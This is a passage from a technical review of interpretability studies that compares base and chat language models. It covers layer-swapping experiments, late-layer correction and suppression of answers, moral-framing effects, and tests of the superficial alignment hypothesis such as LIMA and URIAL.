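Exchanging the late layers changed the top-ranked token about equally often, in 48.6% of cases on the base state and 52.9% on the chat state. But it moved the chat model's token to the top in only 22.3% of cases on the base state, compared with 51.3% on the chat state. On the base state, the chat model's late layers often changed the top token to a token other than the chat model's choice.

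The portable part also depends on the kind of prompt. On a set with more factual and reasoning questions, running the chat model's late layers on the base state moved the margin 1.18 logits away from the chat model's token. C was +1.81, so on the chat state the same layers still moved the margin toward that token, by about 0.63 logits. If the late layers simply favoured the chat model's vocabulary, their effect should not have changed direction between the two states.

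These effects are on single tokens, but a single token can affect whether a model solves a problem. Zhou tested Meta's instruction-tuned Llama on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Where it first disagreed with the base model, Zhou forced it to take either its own token or the base model's, then let it continue normally. It solved 74.9% of the problems after taking its own token and 71.7% after taking the base model's. The final Tulu 3 model, which descends from the same Llama base, solved 80.9% and 78.4%, respectively. The differences are small but statistically detectable.

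In the first version of the paper, Zhou also looked for the late-layer features that respond to the changed state. He used *crosscoders*, which learn a shared dictionary of features from two models, on the final MLPs of three model families. The 200 most influential features accounted for 26% to 48% of the interaction in the final layers. Inserting the chat model's middle-to-late computation into the weak hybrid (base state, chat late stack) recovered 1.71 logits, but only 0.13 of that passed through the selected features. This is evidence that earlier layers activate some of the late features, but it doesn't explain most of the recovery.

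### Seven descendants of one Llama base

Pairs from different families differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in post-training. Zhou therefore used 1,400 prompts to compare seven models descended from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Descendant | C in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 | −0.670 to −0.413 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | +0.458 | +0.415 to +0.499 |
| R1-Distill | +1.391 | +1.274 to +1.507 |
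| Meta Instruct | +1.570 | +1.447 to +1.693 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 | +1.561 to +1.735 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | +1.732 | +1.641 to +1.830 |
| Tulu 3, final | +2.202 | +2.091 to +2.322 |

OpenMath2 is the exception. Its developers fine-tuned the base model on mathematics problems with worked solutions, so mathematics prompts are the fair test of its late effect. On those prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits when run on the base model's state and 3.275 when run on its own, for a C of −0.154. The late change is large, and all of it appears when the late layers run on the base model's state.

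The topic of the prompts does not explain this, because the instruction-following descendants had a higher C on mathematics prompts (+1.670) than on instruction prompts (+0.959). Zhou suggests that the base model's middle layers may already hold useful candidates for a mathematics answer, which OpenMath2's late layers only need to refine. Following general instructions may require the earlier layers to determine what kind of reply to give. This is a hypothesis, and the training recipes also differ in many other ways, including the amount and type of data.

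This late effect would look as dependent on the rest of the model as a chat model's if we measured it only in OpenMath2 itself. The difference shows up only when we measure the effect on the base model's state.

Zhou ran two further controls to test whether any extra training would produce a positive C, training the Llama base further on code in one and on biomedical text in the other. Average prediction loss on held-out text from the training domain fell by 4.66% for the code model and 4.81% for the biomedical model. On the common prompts, C was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model. On prompts from their own domains, it was +0.027 for the code model and +0.283 for the biomedical model.

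These controls are weaker evidence than OpenMath2 because they were small adaptations, not full post-training runs, and a late stack that barely changed would also produce a C near zero. They do show that a model can measurably learn a new domain without developing the pattern seen in chat models. The biomedical result also shows that a modest interaction can arise without any instruction-following data.

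The Tulu 3 values rise from +0.458 after supervised fine-tuning to +1.732 after preference training and +2.202 at the end. Most of this rise occurs during preference training, but Zhou does not assign causes to the stages. Small differences between models deserve little weight because the choice of prompts alone can move the result by 0.3 logits. Meta's model had a C of 1.253 on the 600-prompt set and 1.570 on this one.

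### The same replies with familiar or invented cues

We can't tell from released models which difference in training matters, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. Each training example contained a short problem whose answer had to appear in one of four forms: plain text, a JSON object, an XML field, or a reversed string. Zhou trained one group of models with an ordinary instruction naming the form, and the other with an invented code, such as "DAX", that always stood for the same form.

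The two training sets had 1,928 examples each, with byte-for-byte identical replies, and the training loss covered only the replies. For each group, Zhou trained three copies of each of two base models, using different random seeds. Both groups produced the requested form in at least 99.8% of cases.

| Base model and training run | C with invented codes | C with familiar instructions | Difference |
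|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first run | +3.88 | +0.83 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, second run | +9.87 | +0.37 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, third run | +5.71 | +1.58 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | −2.45 | −4.55 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | −2.50 | −6.22 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | +2.91 | −3.82 | +6.73 |

Invented codes raised C by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. C rose for all six seeds, but the size of the increase varied by a factor of about three on each base model. The averages are rough because there were so few runs.

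The likely reason is that a base model already responds to "answer in JSON" in its lower layers but has learned no meaning for "DAX", so fine-tuning has to teach it the code. The late layers could in principle do all the decoding, since their attention can still reach the code's position. The higher C suggests that training placed at least part of the decoding below the 60% boundary and that the late layers came to rely on it.

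On Llama, five of the six absolute values are negative, meaning that the fine-tuned late stack had a larger effect on the base state than on its own. This may be because the fine-tuned lower layers already push strongly towards the right form, which leaves less for the late layers to add. On the base state, the late layers have to produce the whole change themselves, so their effect is larger. On Llama, then, the invented codes made the two parts less interchangeable, but this does not show that the late stack could not work without its own upstream state.

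The choice of comparison token also matters. Zhou first compared the correct token with the base model's best alternative under each group's own prompt. Because the prompts differed, those alternatives matched in only 2 of 468 pairs, and Zhou switched to a single shared alternative before pooling the results. Using the correct token's logit alone gives +2.15 on Qwen (interval 0.06 to 5.05) and +4.13 on Llama (2.11 to 5.63). The Llama estimate hardly changes, but the Qwen estimate falls by more than half and its interval almost reaches zero.

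The experiment still shows that two fine-tuned models can give the same replies while dividing the computation differently between their layers, which comparisons of released models could not establish. A chat model's behavior is therefore not enough to determine how post-training distributed the change across its layers.

### Selected tokens and artificial hybrids

The first disagreement is not a typical token, because base and chat models agree at many positions. Zhou therefore repeated the test on randomly chosen later disagreements, where C was 56% as large as at the first. Scoring the same pair of tokens earlier in the text, before the models diverged, gave a C only 3% as large. The interaction occurs at disagreements in general and is strongest at the first one, so its size there is not an average over everything a chat model writes.

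The chat models also ran on plain text without their usual template, because the template would have given the two models different tokens at different positions, and one model's state would not have fitted into the other. The template accounted for more than half of the delay in settling on chat-written text, so leaving it out is a limitation. When Zhou no longer required a shared history and used text that each model had generated itself, C was +1.51 on the chat models' text and +1.49 on the base models'.

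A more serious concern is that neither hybrid was trained as a single network, and a defect in the hybrids could produce a misleading positive C. Suppose both were so scrambled that their margins between the two tokens were about zero. Then Δ_B would be about equal to the base model's lead for its own token, and Δ_D to the chat model's lead for its own. Chat models are usually more confident, so C would be positive even though we would have learned nothing about how the layers interact.

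Several results make complete scrambling unlikely. The chat model's late layers, run on the base model's state, ranked the chat model's token first in 22% of cases, which a scrambled network with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens would not do. OpenMath2's late layers had their full effect in a hybrid built the same way. When Zhou moved the state gradually from the base model's to the chat model's, the margin increased smoothly. Scrambled versions of this state change, with the same magnitude, produced only 0.31 times the real effect.

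A rotation between the two models' internal formats does not explain the result either. Zhou fitted a rotation that aligned one model's states with the other's and applied it to held-out examples, and the interaction only changed from +1.609 to +1.615. None of these checks rules out the possibility that milder damage to the hybrids inflates C somewhat.

The exact position of the boundary matters less than one might expect.

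| Start of the late stack | Average C |
|---|---|
| 40% depth | +1.667 |
| 50% depth | +1.795 |
| 60% depth | +1.692 |
| 70% depth | +1.418 |
| 80% depth | +1.146 |
| 90% depth | +0.843 |
| Final layer only | +0.340 |

C was positive in all five families at every boundary. It declined gradually as the late stack got shorter, but even the final layer had a larger effect on the state it normally receives than on the other model's state. The sweep gives no evidence of a single depth at which an assistant module begins.

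### Changes that the late layers only pass on

The upstream-change reading bears most directly on how much the chat model's upstream state achieves with the base model's late layers, which C does not measure. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides striking examples of this quantity. The experiment joined base models, at many different depths, to versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

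In one task, models had to classify negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false. The score, d′, is zero at chance and negative when a model systematically ranks the statements backwards. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored −0.87, and the fine-tuned version scored 4.15, the maximum possible. A hybrid with the first 12 of the 32 layers from the fine-tuned model and the other 20 from the base model also scored 4.15. A hybrid with the first 16 layers from the base model and the last 16 from the fine-tuned model scored −0.94.

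So the base model's upper layers gave the right answers once the lower layers supplied a better state, and the fine-tuned upper layers could not correct a bad one. This matches the last row of the predictions table, where only the earlier layers changed in a way that matters. In OLMo 2 7B, the correction also arose in the middle layers, between about layers 9 and 16.

In another task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Fine-tuning made them worse at this, and much of the decline came from the early layers. Putting the first eight fine-tuned layers of Apertus under the base model's upper layers lowered d′ on textbook summaries from +0.43 to −0.50, below the fully fine-tuned model's −0.04.

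Laubrock found that 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids did so on this task. On ordinary factual statements, which fine-tuning had barely affected, only one of 28 hybrids did. All the hybrids still wrote fluent text. Joining the models therefore does little general damage, but near chance level a small disturbance can reorder the answers. Laubrock also cautions that early layers can carry a difference into another network even if the model doesn't compute it there.

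Work on a different behaviour also points to the middle layers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the last stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of such hints. They took the checkpoints from before and after that stage and, in each one, replaced only the attention patterns in six middle layers with the other's. This shifted the effect of the hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

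The first controls for Tulu failed the criterion set in advance. Some random sets of layers moved the effect just as far, which Gupta, Zhang and Jin traced to layer 17, where an attention head passes on the hint's influence. In a second round that excluded this layer, all 20 random sets in each model moved the effect by less than 30%. This compares two stages of post-training, not a base and a chat model, but it shows how a change in middle-layer attention can determine an answer that later heads write out.

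Both studies chose tasks in which the model must combine pieces of its input, either a statement with its negation or a question with a misleading hint. Many first disagreements in general text concern wording or format instead. The earlier layers may plausibly decide the output on the combining tasks, while both the earlier and late layers contribute to choices of wording and format.

### Why studies place the change at different depths

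Two papers report seemingly incompatible findings about where in the network post-training has its effects. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) located them in the middle of the network. Zhao and colleagues (ACL 2026) found that the final layers change most, but that training the middle layers works best.

Chaudhury used Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and 80 pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other. One layer at a time, Chaudhury replaced the base model's state with the tuned model's and measured how much more probable the preferred reply became relative to the rejected one. The effect was largest in the middle layers and small in the earliest and latest ones.

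If the replacement covered the whole residual stream, the small effect at the end is puzzling. The tuned model's state after the last layer contains its entire prediction, so putting that state into the base model should reproduce most of the tuned model's preference. A larger effect in the middle would then mean that the hybrids showed a stronger preference than the tuned model, as some of Laubrock's did.

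The study's second line of evidence was a *LASSO regression*, a statistical method that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. It used the distance between the two models' states at each layer to predict the gain from the replacement. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, of −0.18. Chaudhury takes this as confirmation that a single middle layer dominates, but the coefficient is negative, so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one predictor from a group of similar ones, and distances at neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together.

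The paper also describes the tuned model inconsistently, as a product of supervised fine-tuning in the methods section and of direct preference optimisation in a figure. With one small model pair, the result is weak evidence that middle layers matter for preferred replies, and it can't establish where preference training in particular takes effect.

Zhao and colleagues found that the base and fine-tuned models' states diverge in the late layers, and that fine-tuning also changed the weights most there. In OLMo2-13B, the size of the update rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it travels back toward the early layers.

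Exchanging whole blocks of layers between the two models, however, barely changed accuracy on MMLU. Replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered it by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to rank the layers. The results fit the earlier finding that exchanging Gemma's late MLPs left its exam scores roughly unchanged.

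Zhao and colleagues found much larger differences in their training experiments. OLMo2-7B did best on grade-school mathematics when they trained only one fifth of its layers. By their notation this is the second fifth from the input, although they call it upper-middle, and it lies well below the point where Zhou's late stack begins. In OLMo2-1B, training only the top fifth gave 13.5% accuracy, against 19% for training all layers. They also divided OLMo2-13B into tenths and evaluated it on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. Training the fifth segment gave the best result (47.7%) and training the last gave the worst (38.2%).

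These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. The distance between two models' states at a given layer includes the effects of every change made below it. Suppose fine-tuning alters only layer 8 of a 32-layer model, adding a difference of length 1 to the state, and each of the 24 layers above makes that difference 10% longer. At the output, its length is nearly 10. Comparing the two models' states would show the largest difference at the end of the network, even though fine-tuning changed only the weights in layer 8.

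The size of a weight update is also a poor guide to its importance, since a small change in a middle layer can change the output of every layer above it. Training only the middle layers shows what they can learn while the others stay fixed, but not where the same ability ends up in ordinary post-training, which can change every layer.

Zhou's interaction is compatible with all of this. If a middle layer learns to recognise the kind of reply a request calls for, and late layers learn to act on that new signal, then C would be positive, the states would differ most near the output, and training the middle layers would work well. An unconditional late override would explain why the states differ most near the output, but it would not predict the other two results.

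## Late layers that correct or suppress an answer

Late layers can change the wording of a reply without affecting whether it is right. If they turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, their effect is not purely stylistic. Several studies have tracked individual answers through the layers to see whether this happens, though only some compare base and chat models.

### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

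In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng built 278 pairs of short texts. The texts in a pair differ only in an expression such as a negation, which flips the correct answer. One text might state that something is allowed and the other that it is not, with the same two candidate answers for both. Let m_a(ℓ) and m_b(ℓ) be the logit lead of the first candidate over the second at layer ℓ in the two texts. Deng tracks the difference:

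D(ℓ) = m_a(ℓ) − m_b(ℓ)

The subtraction removes any preference for one word that doesn't depend on the negation. For example, if a layer favours "yes" by 2 logits in both texts, D is zero. Where D has the opposite sign to its final value, the negation shifts the layer's prediction in the wrong direction. The *wrong-dip* is the largest such shift between 25% and 90% depth.

The dip could be an artefact of the lens. It shrank with a tuned lens trained on the same kind of text, but returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to undo the effect. The middle layers may also have already held the right answer in a form that only the first lens could decode.

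Deng therefore copied the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. This transplant pushed the model towards the wrong answer, so the lean towards that answer was not an artifact of the logit lens. But the two methods can give very different estimates of its size. For Llama, the dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with the transplant. The comparison of nine base-chat pairs uses the transplant.

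| Pair | Chat model's dip minus base model's | t statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |

Post-training made the dip clearly larger in Qwen2.5 from 3B parameters upward, and slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B. All the models still answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so these changes aren't visible in their outputs. The Llama reversal is weak evidence on its own, because Llama's dip was already close to zero and a t statistic of −2.31 would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The table does show that the strong amplification in Qwen2.5 is not a general effect of post-training, as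 it is absent even in Qwen3-8B, from the same developer.

For a typical item in Deng's measurements, the correction was over before the late stack began, if the late stack starts at 60% depth as in Zhou's experiments. Deng measured the last depth at which the decoded preference still disagreed with the output. On average, this was 34% of the way through the stack for the Mistral chat model and 55% to 59% for the 32B Qwen models. Even in the 32B models, Deng classed only 13% to 19% of items as late-binding.

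Some reversals come very late. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics. In 17 of 33 cases with a wrong early guess, later layers of Gemma-3-27B overwrote the guess, and the model settled again only after 95% depth. In the other 16 cases, it had settled by 74% depth. The depth at which an answer settles can therefore vary even within one model on one kind of problem.

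### Damaging the layers that correct

If late layers correct some answers, weakening those layers should break the corrected answers and leave the rest alone. Deng removed the contribution of the last 15% of layers in a 7B Qwen2.5 model, and accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. But the answer changed for 11% of the items in the third with the largest dips, and for none in the third with the smallest. In a harder task, where the model had to keep track of who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

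Compressing late layers gave a similar result. When Deng replaced the weight matrices of late MLPs in small Qwen2.5 models with *low-rank* approximations, which keep only the strongest patterns in each matrix, items with large dips were three to seven times as likely to flip. Removing a block of late layers also affected these items most, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. *Quantization*, which stores every weight with fewer digits and so adds small errors throughout the model, broke answers regardless of the size of their dips.

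Removing half of the MLP channels in the middle layers also flipped items with large dips more often, so the link is not entirely specific to the late layers. A large dip may therefore indicate an answer that depends on several stages of processing, any of which can fail.

These experiments show that late layers affect the substance of a minority of answers, not just how politely they are worded. However, the base models also have wrong-dips, and late compression broke high-dip items in them too. Pretrained models already make late corrections, and post-training changes how much they rely on them.

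### The same answers without the detour

Comparing released models does not settle whether post-training itself enlarged the dip. Deng tested this more directly by fine-tuning base models on such pairs. One version of the training rewarded only the correct output. The other added a penalty whenever the logit lens showed a middle layer leaning towards the wrong answer. Deng then measured the dip again with transplants, because a model could avoid the penalty by changing only what the lens reads.

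| Base model | Dip before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Ordinary fine-tuning enlarged the dip in both Qwen models, so we know training caused the increase in these cases. With the penalty, the dip was 67% and 70% smaller than in the untrained models. The two versions had the same accuracy on new items at 1.5B (100%) and almost the same at 7B (100% and 99.6%).

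A model can therefore learn to give the right answers with or without the detour, which counts against treating late correction as extra computation that the answers require. In the 1.5B model, the penalty also moved the last disagreement with the output from 46% to 23% depth, though this was measured with the same lens that the penalty acted on. The more direct route also had a practical advantage. After low-rank compression of the middle layers, the 7B model trained with the penalty kept 94.3% accuracy, versus 87.2% for the ordinary version. The difference was clear in two of three training runs and borderline in the third.

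All of this concerns short fine-tuning runs on narrow tasks. A full post-training run must fit many more behaviours at once, and the model may not be able to avoid the detour for all of them, even though it can for negation.

Another of Deng's experiments comes close to testing the override reading directly. Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse an existing preference, and both learned the reversal perfectly within 150 training steps. In Qwen, the middle layers still strongly favored the old answer, and the last disagreement with the output moved from 52% to 64% depth. In Llama, it moved slightly earlier, from 44% to 41%. Deng describes Qwen's change as a late patch over an intact preference and Llama's as a rewrite in the middle layers. This difference wasn't visible in the size of the weight changes, since about half of the change was in the upper half of the layers in both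 models.

The contrast is suggestive, but Deng did not include this experiment in the transplant check, and the logit lens is unreliable for comparing these two model families. If the contrast holds up, the same training data can produce an override in one model and an upstream change in another.

### Correct counts that do not reach the output

Late layers can also suppress a correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

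Yet a linear probe could read the correct count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, so some of the information was lost before that point. Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention in the final layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the final MLP by another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP.

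It is somewhat too strong to describe this as suppression of a correct answer. Datta and colleagues plotted the gap only for prompts that the model got wrong, where the gap has to be positive at the output. It would widen towards the end even if no layer had ever favoured the correct count. The probe results aren't conclusive either, because Rana's experiments on factual questions showed that a state can contain an answer well before the model uses it.

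Better evidence comes from Datta and colleagues, who copied the activity of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from one prompt into another with a different answer. If the head passed on the correct count, this should have moved the prediction towards the first prompt's answer. Instead, the prediction moved 10% to 15% of the way in the opposite direction, so at least one late component pushes against the correct count.

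The base models have the same late pattern, in the same final MLPs and attention heads, so post-training did not cause it. Instruction tuning mainly changed which wrong strategy a model used. Most of the tuned models alternate between "1" and "2" and reach about 40% accuracy. Someone who saw only the chat models might have mistaken the pattern for an assistant-style override of a sound base prediction.

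### Choosing between money soon and money later

A model's internal states can contain information that its answers ignore, but this does not by itself establish that late layers suppressed it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found such a gap in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model. The prompts set a deadline and offered a choice such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one in about half of cases. Its choice depended almost entirely on which option was presented first, although its internal states ordered deadlines from seconds to centuries.

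To find where the choice becomes fixed, they copied the residual stream from one prompt into another at different depths, in nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Copying had half of its full effect on the choice at 65% to 70% depth and its full effect by 80%. By then, the copied states contained all the information from the prompt that distinguishes the two choices.

This alone can't rule out late suppression, because the last layers would process a copied state the same way as an original one. But other results don't support late suppression. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trace the loss to the tokens between the user's turn and the reply, where attention reduces the graded deadline to a simple preference for sooner or later. Pushing the state towards long-term choices worked best at layers 19 to 22 of 36 and became less effective in later layers.

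With a two-year deadline, Qwen3-4B, an earlier model that can also write out its reasoning, gave the same answer in both orders for 65% of prompts, while the newer model did so for none. Yet the copying experiment gave nearly the same curve for both models. Differences in training had changed what determines the choice but had little effect on the depth at which it becomes fixed.

### Moral framing: information that the base model leaves unused

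*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper on moral judgments, shows a different kind of change, in which post-training connects existing information to the answer. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote 100 dilemmas based on *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each with a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of the same event. They asked Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified and measured the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No".

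Switching from the condemning to the sympathetic version raised this difference by 12.18 logits in the chat model (interval 9.48 to 14.82) and by 0.04 in the base model (−0.09 to 0.16). But a probe could tell the two versions apart from the base model's states with 92% accuracy, compared with 97% in the chat model. The base model therefore encodes the framing about as well as the chat model does, but its answer doesn't depend on the framing.

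Konrad and colleagues next compared two directions in the residual stream, one that separates sympathetic from condemning versions and one that raises "Yes" over "No". In the base model the two are almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.05, but in the chat model the cosine rises to 0.31 at layer 25 of 34. Ten attention heads in nearby layers account for much of the 12.18-logit shift. Replacing their output with its average over all prompts reduced the shift to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads left it almost unchanged.

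Post-training seems to have rerouted information about the framing that was already there, so that the judgment now depends on it. A fixed late override cannot explain why the judgment differs between two versions of a dilemma, because a bonus added to "No" would apply to both versions and cancel when we subtract one from the other. The late-computation reading doesn't fit well either, because the late layers didn't have to work out the framing. Konrad and colleagues found that copying the state at layer 20 from one version into the other carried over 52% or 89% of the effect on the judgment, depending on the direction.

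Rerouting still counts as a late-layer change under the 60% definition, since the ten heads lie at roughly 70% to 75% depth, but it doesn't add much new processing. Zhou's layer exchange would be a useful further test. If only the connection is new, the chat model's late layers should produce much of the framing effect even on the base model's state.

The base model may simply not have treated the prompt as a question to answer, and the experiment doesn't exclude this explanation for its result. Its interval is about twenty times narrower than the chat model's, which suggests that its preference for "Yes" or "No" hardly changed in response to the dilemmas. Giving it a few solved examples first would show whether it can use the framing once it is answering.

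Evidence from other models is mixed. Ten broadly similar chat models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families all showed the framing effect, but only Gemma-3-4B had a base version for comparison. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 models and also finds that base models already contain the relevant moral information, which supervised fine-tuning then reshapes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that instruction tuning barely changed how the effects of moral content were divided among attention heads, but did change their total size, with results ranging from a 48% drop in Llama-3.2-1B to a 20% rise in Qwen2.5-14B. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning generally reroutes computation through new heads, although the study measured responses to moral content, not framing.

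### Does a harder question take more layers?

If late settling were a form of deliberation, models should settle later on harder questions. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) roughly tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the final answer became the top prediction and stayed there, then correlated this depth with whether the answer was wrong, which serves here as a stand-in for difficulty.

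The correlations were mostly positive but weak. Kim and colleagues report that 97% were above zero and 80% were below 0.3, but the values in their table give 95% and 68%. A correlation of 0.3 means one variable accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Right and wrong answers also gained most of their probability in one abrupt rise, at about the same layers.

The five models include Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, so we can check whether post-training strengthens the link between depth and difficulty. Averaged over the 17 test conditions in the table, the correlation is 0.26 for the base model and 0.23 for the chat model. At least in this pair, the chat model did not adjust its depth to difficulty any more than the base model did.

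The weak positive link between late settling and errors need not reflect extra computation on hard questions. When two options are nearly tied, a small change in any late layer can swap them, so such answers tend to settle later and are more often wrong. Errors are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a model can settle early and confidently on a wrong answer. Deng found that settling depth did not rise steadily as the texts described more complicated relations, although one of the four complexity levels had a design flaw.

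Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may learn to use their layers more flexibly. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrong and right answers differed more in depth on datasets where the model did better. The two largest models in the study did not show this trend. All five models predate the long reinforcement-learning runs used to train current reasoning models, which might behave differently.

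## How often the base model already favours the chat model's word

Researchers have also compared base and chat models by their outputs alone. When a base model processes a chat model's reply, its top prediction for the next word usually matches the word the chat model chose. If the exceptions are few and mainly stylistic, a small change to the final word scores could account for them, which is much of the appeal of the late-override interpretation.

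### A thousand training examples

The usual wording of the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (the paper's term for post-training) shows it which of the formats it has already learned to use in conversation with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

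They tested this on LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with good replies, three quarters of them from web forums and how-to articles, and used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the result, LIMA, with other models from April 2023 on 300 new prompts. Despite the small training set, they judged LIMA's reply equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, though GPT-4's was better in the other 57%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, LIMA's reply was equal or better in 65% of cases.

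Only 13 of LIMA's training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Ranking the chat model's words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and chat models token by token. They had a chat model answer a question, always taking its top-ranked token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the chat model's reply so far, then checked where the base model ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position *unshifted* if that token ranked first, *marginal* if second or third, and *shifted* if lower.

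Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share slightly lower, at 5% to 7%, for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter base and chat models. Two of the three chat models had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Most of the shifted tokens open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello"), introduce a list ("Here", "including"), or signal caution or refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). Another is "Remember", which often begins a closing piece of advice. The words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all the base model's first choice. Shifts also became rarer as the reply went on. After about the first five tokens, the chat model's choice had an average rank below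 5 in the base model.

Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches the language style of an assistant. But stylistic words can differ greatly in their consequences. Replacing an opening "Sure" with "sorry" counts as one shifted token, the same as replacing it with "Hello", even though "Hello" hardly affects what follows and "sorry" usually determines whether the user gets an answer.

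Ranks also don't measure confidence. A position counts as unshifted if the same token ranks first in both models, even if the base model gives it a probability of 0.3 and the chat model gives it 0.99. Yang and colleagues found differences roughly like this, which matter when a model samples its tokens at random instead of always taking the top one.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

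If the base model needs only a change in style, a prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, with general instructions and three example questions answered in a friendly, well-organised style. It is 1,011 tokens long and changes no weights. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table shows the averages.

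| Base model | With a plain prompt | With URIAL | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompted base models performed nearly as well as the chat versions, or better. Lin and colleagues add that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Later tests were less favourable to URIAL. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, which scores a first reply and a follow-up from 1 to 10. URIAL averaged lower than the official chat version in all nine pairs. The difference was only 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B, but 2.34 for Llama-3-70B (6.40 against 8.74) and 2.49 for GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99). URIAL's early success was therefore partly due to the weaker chat models of 2023.

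Much of the gap appeared in the follow-up reply, where URIAL on Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 and the chat model scored 8.51. One cause is that URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the chat version's 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from how its text was generated. Lin and colleagues had always taken the top-ranked token and applied a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the scores of tokens the text already contains. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher randomness, the base version's replies became much worse, but the chat version's did not. A repetition penalty is a very simple edit that affects only the output, so this result gives the override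 reading some support. It also suggests that post-training works partly by making the model more certain of good tokens.

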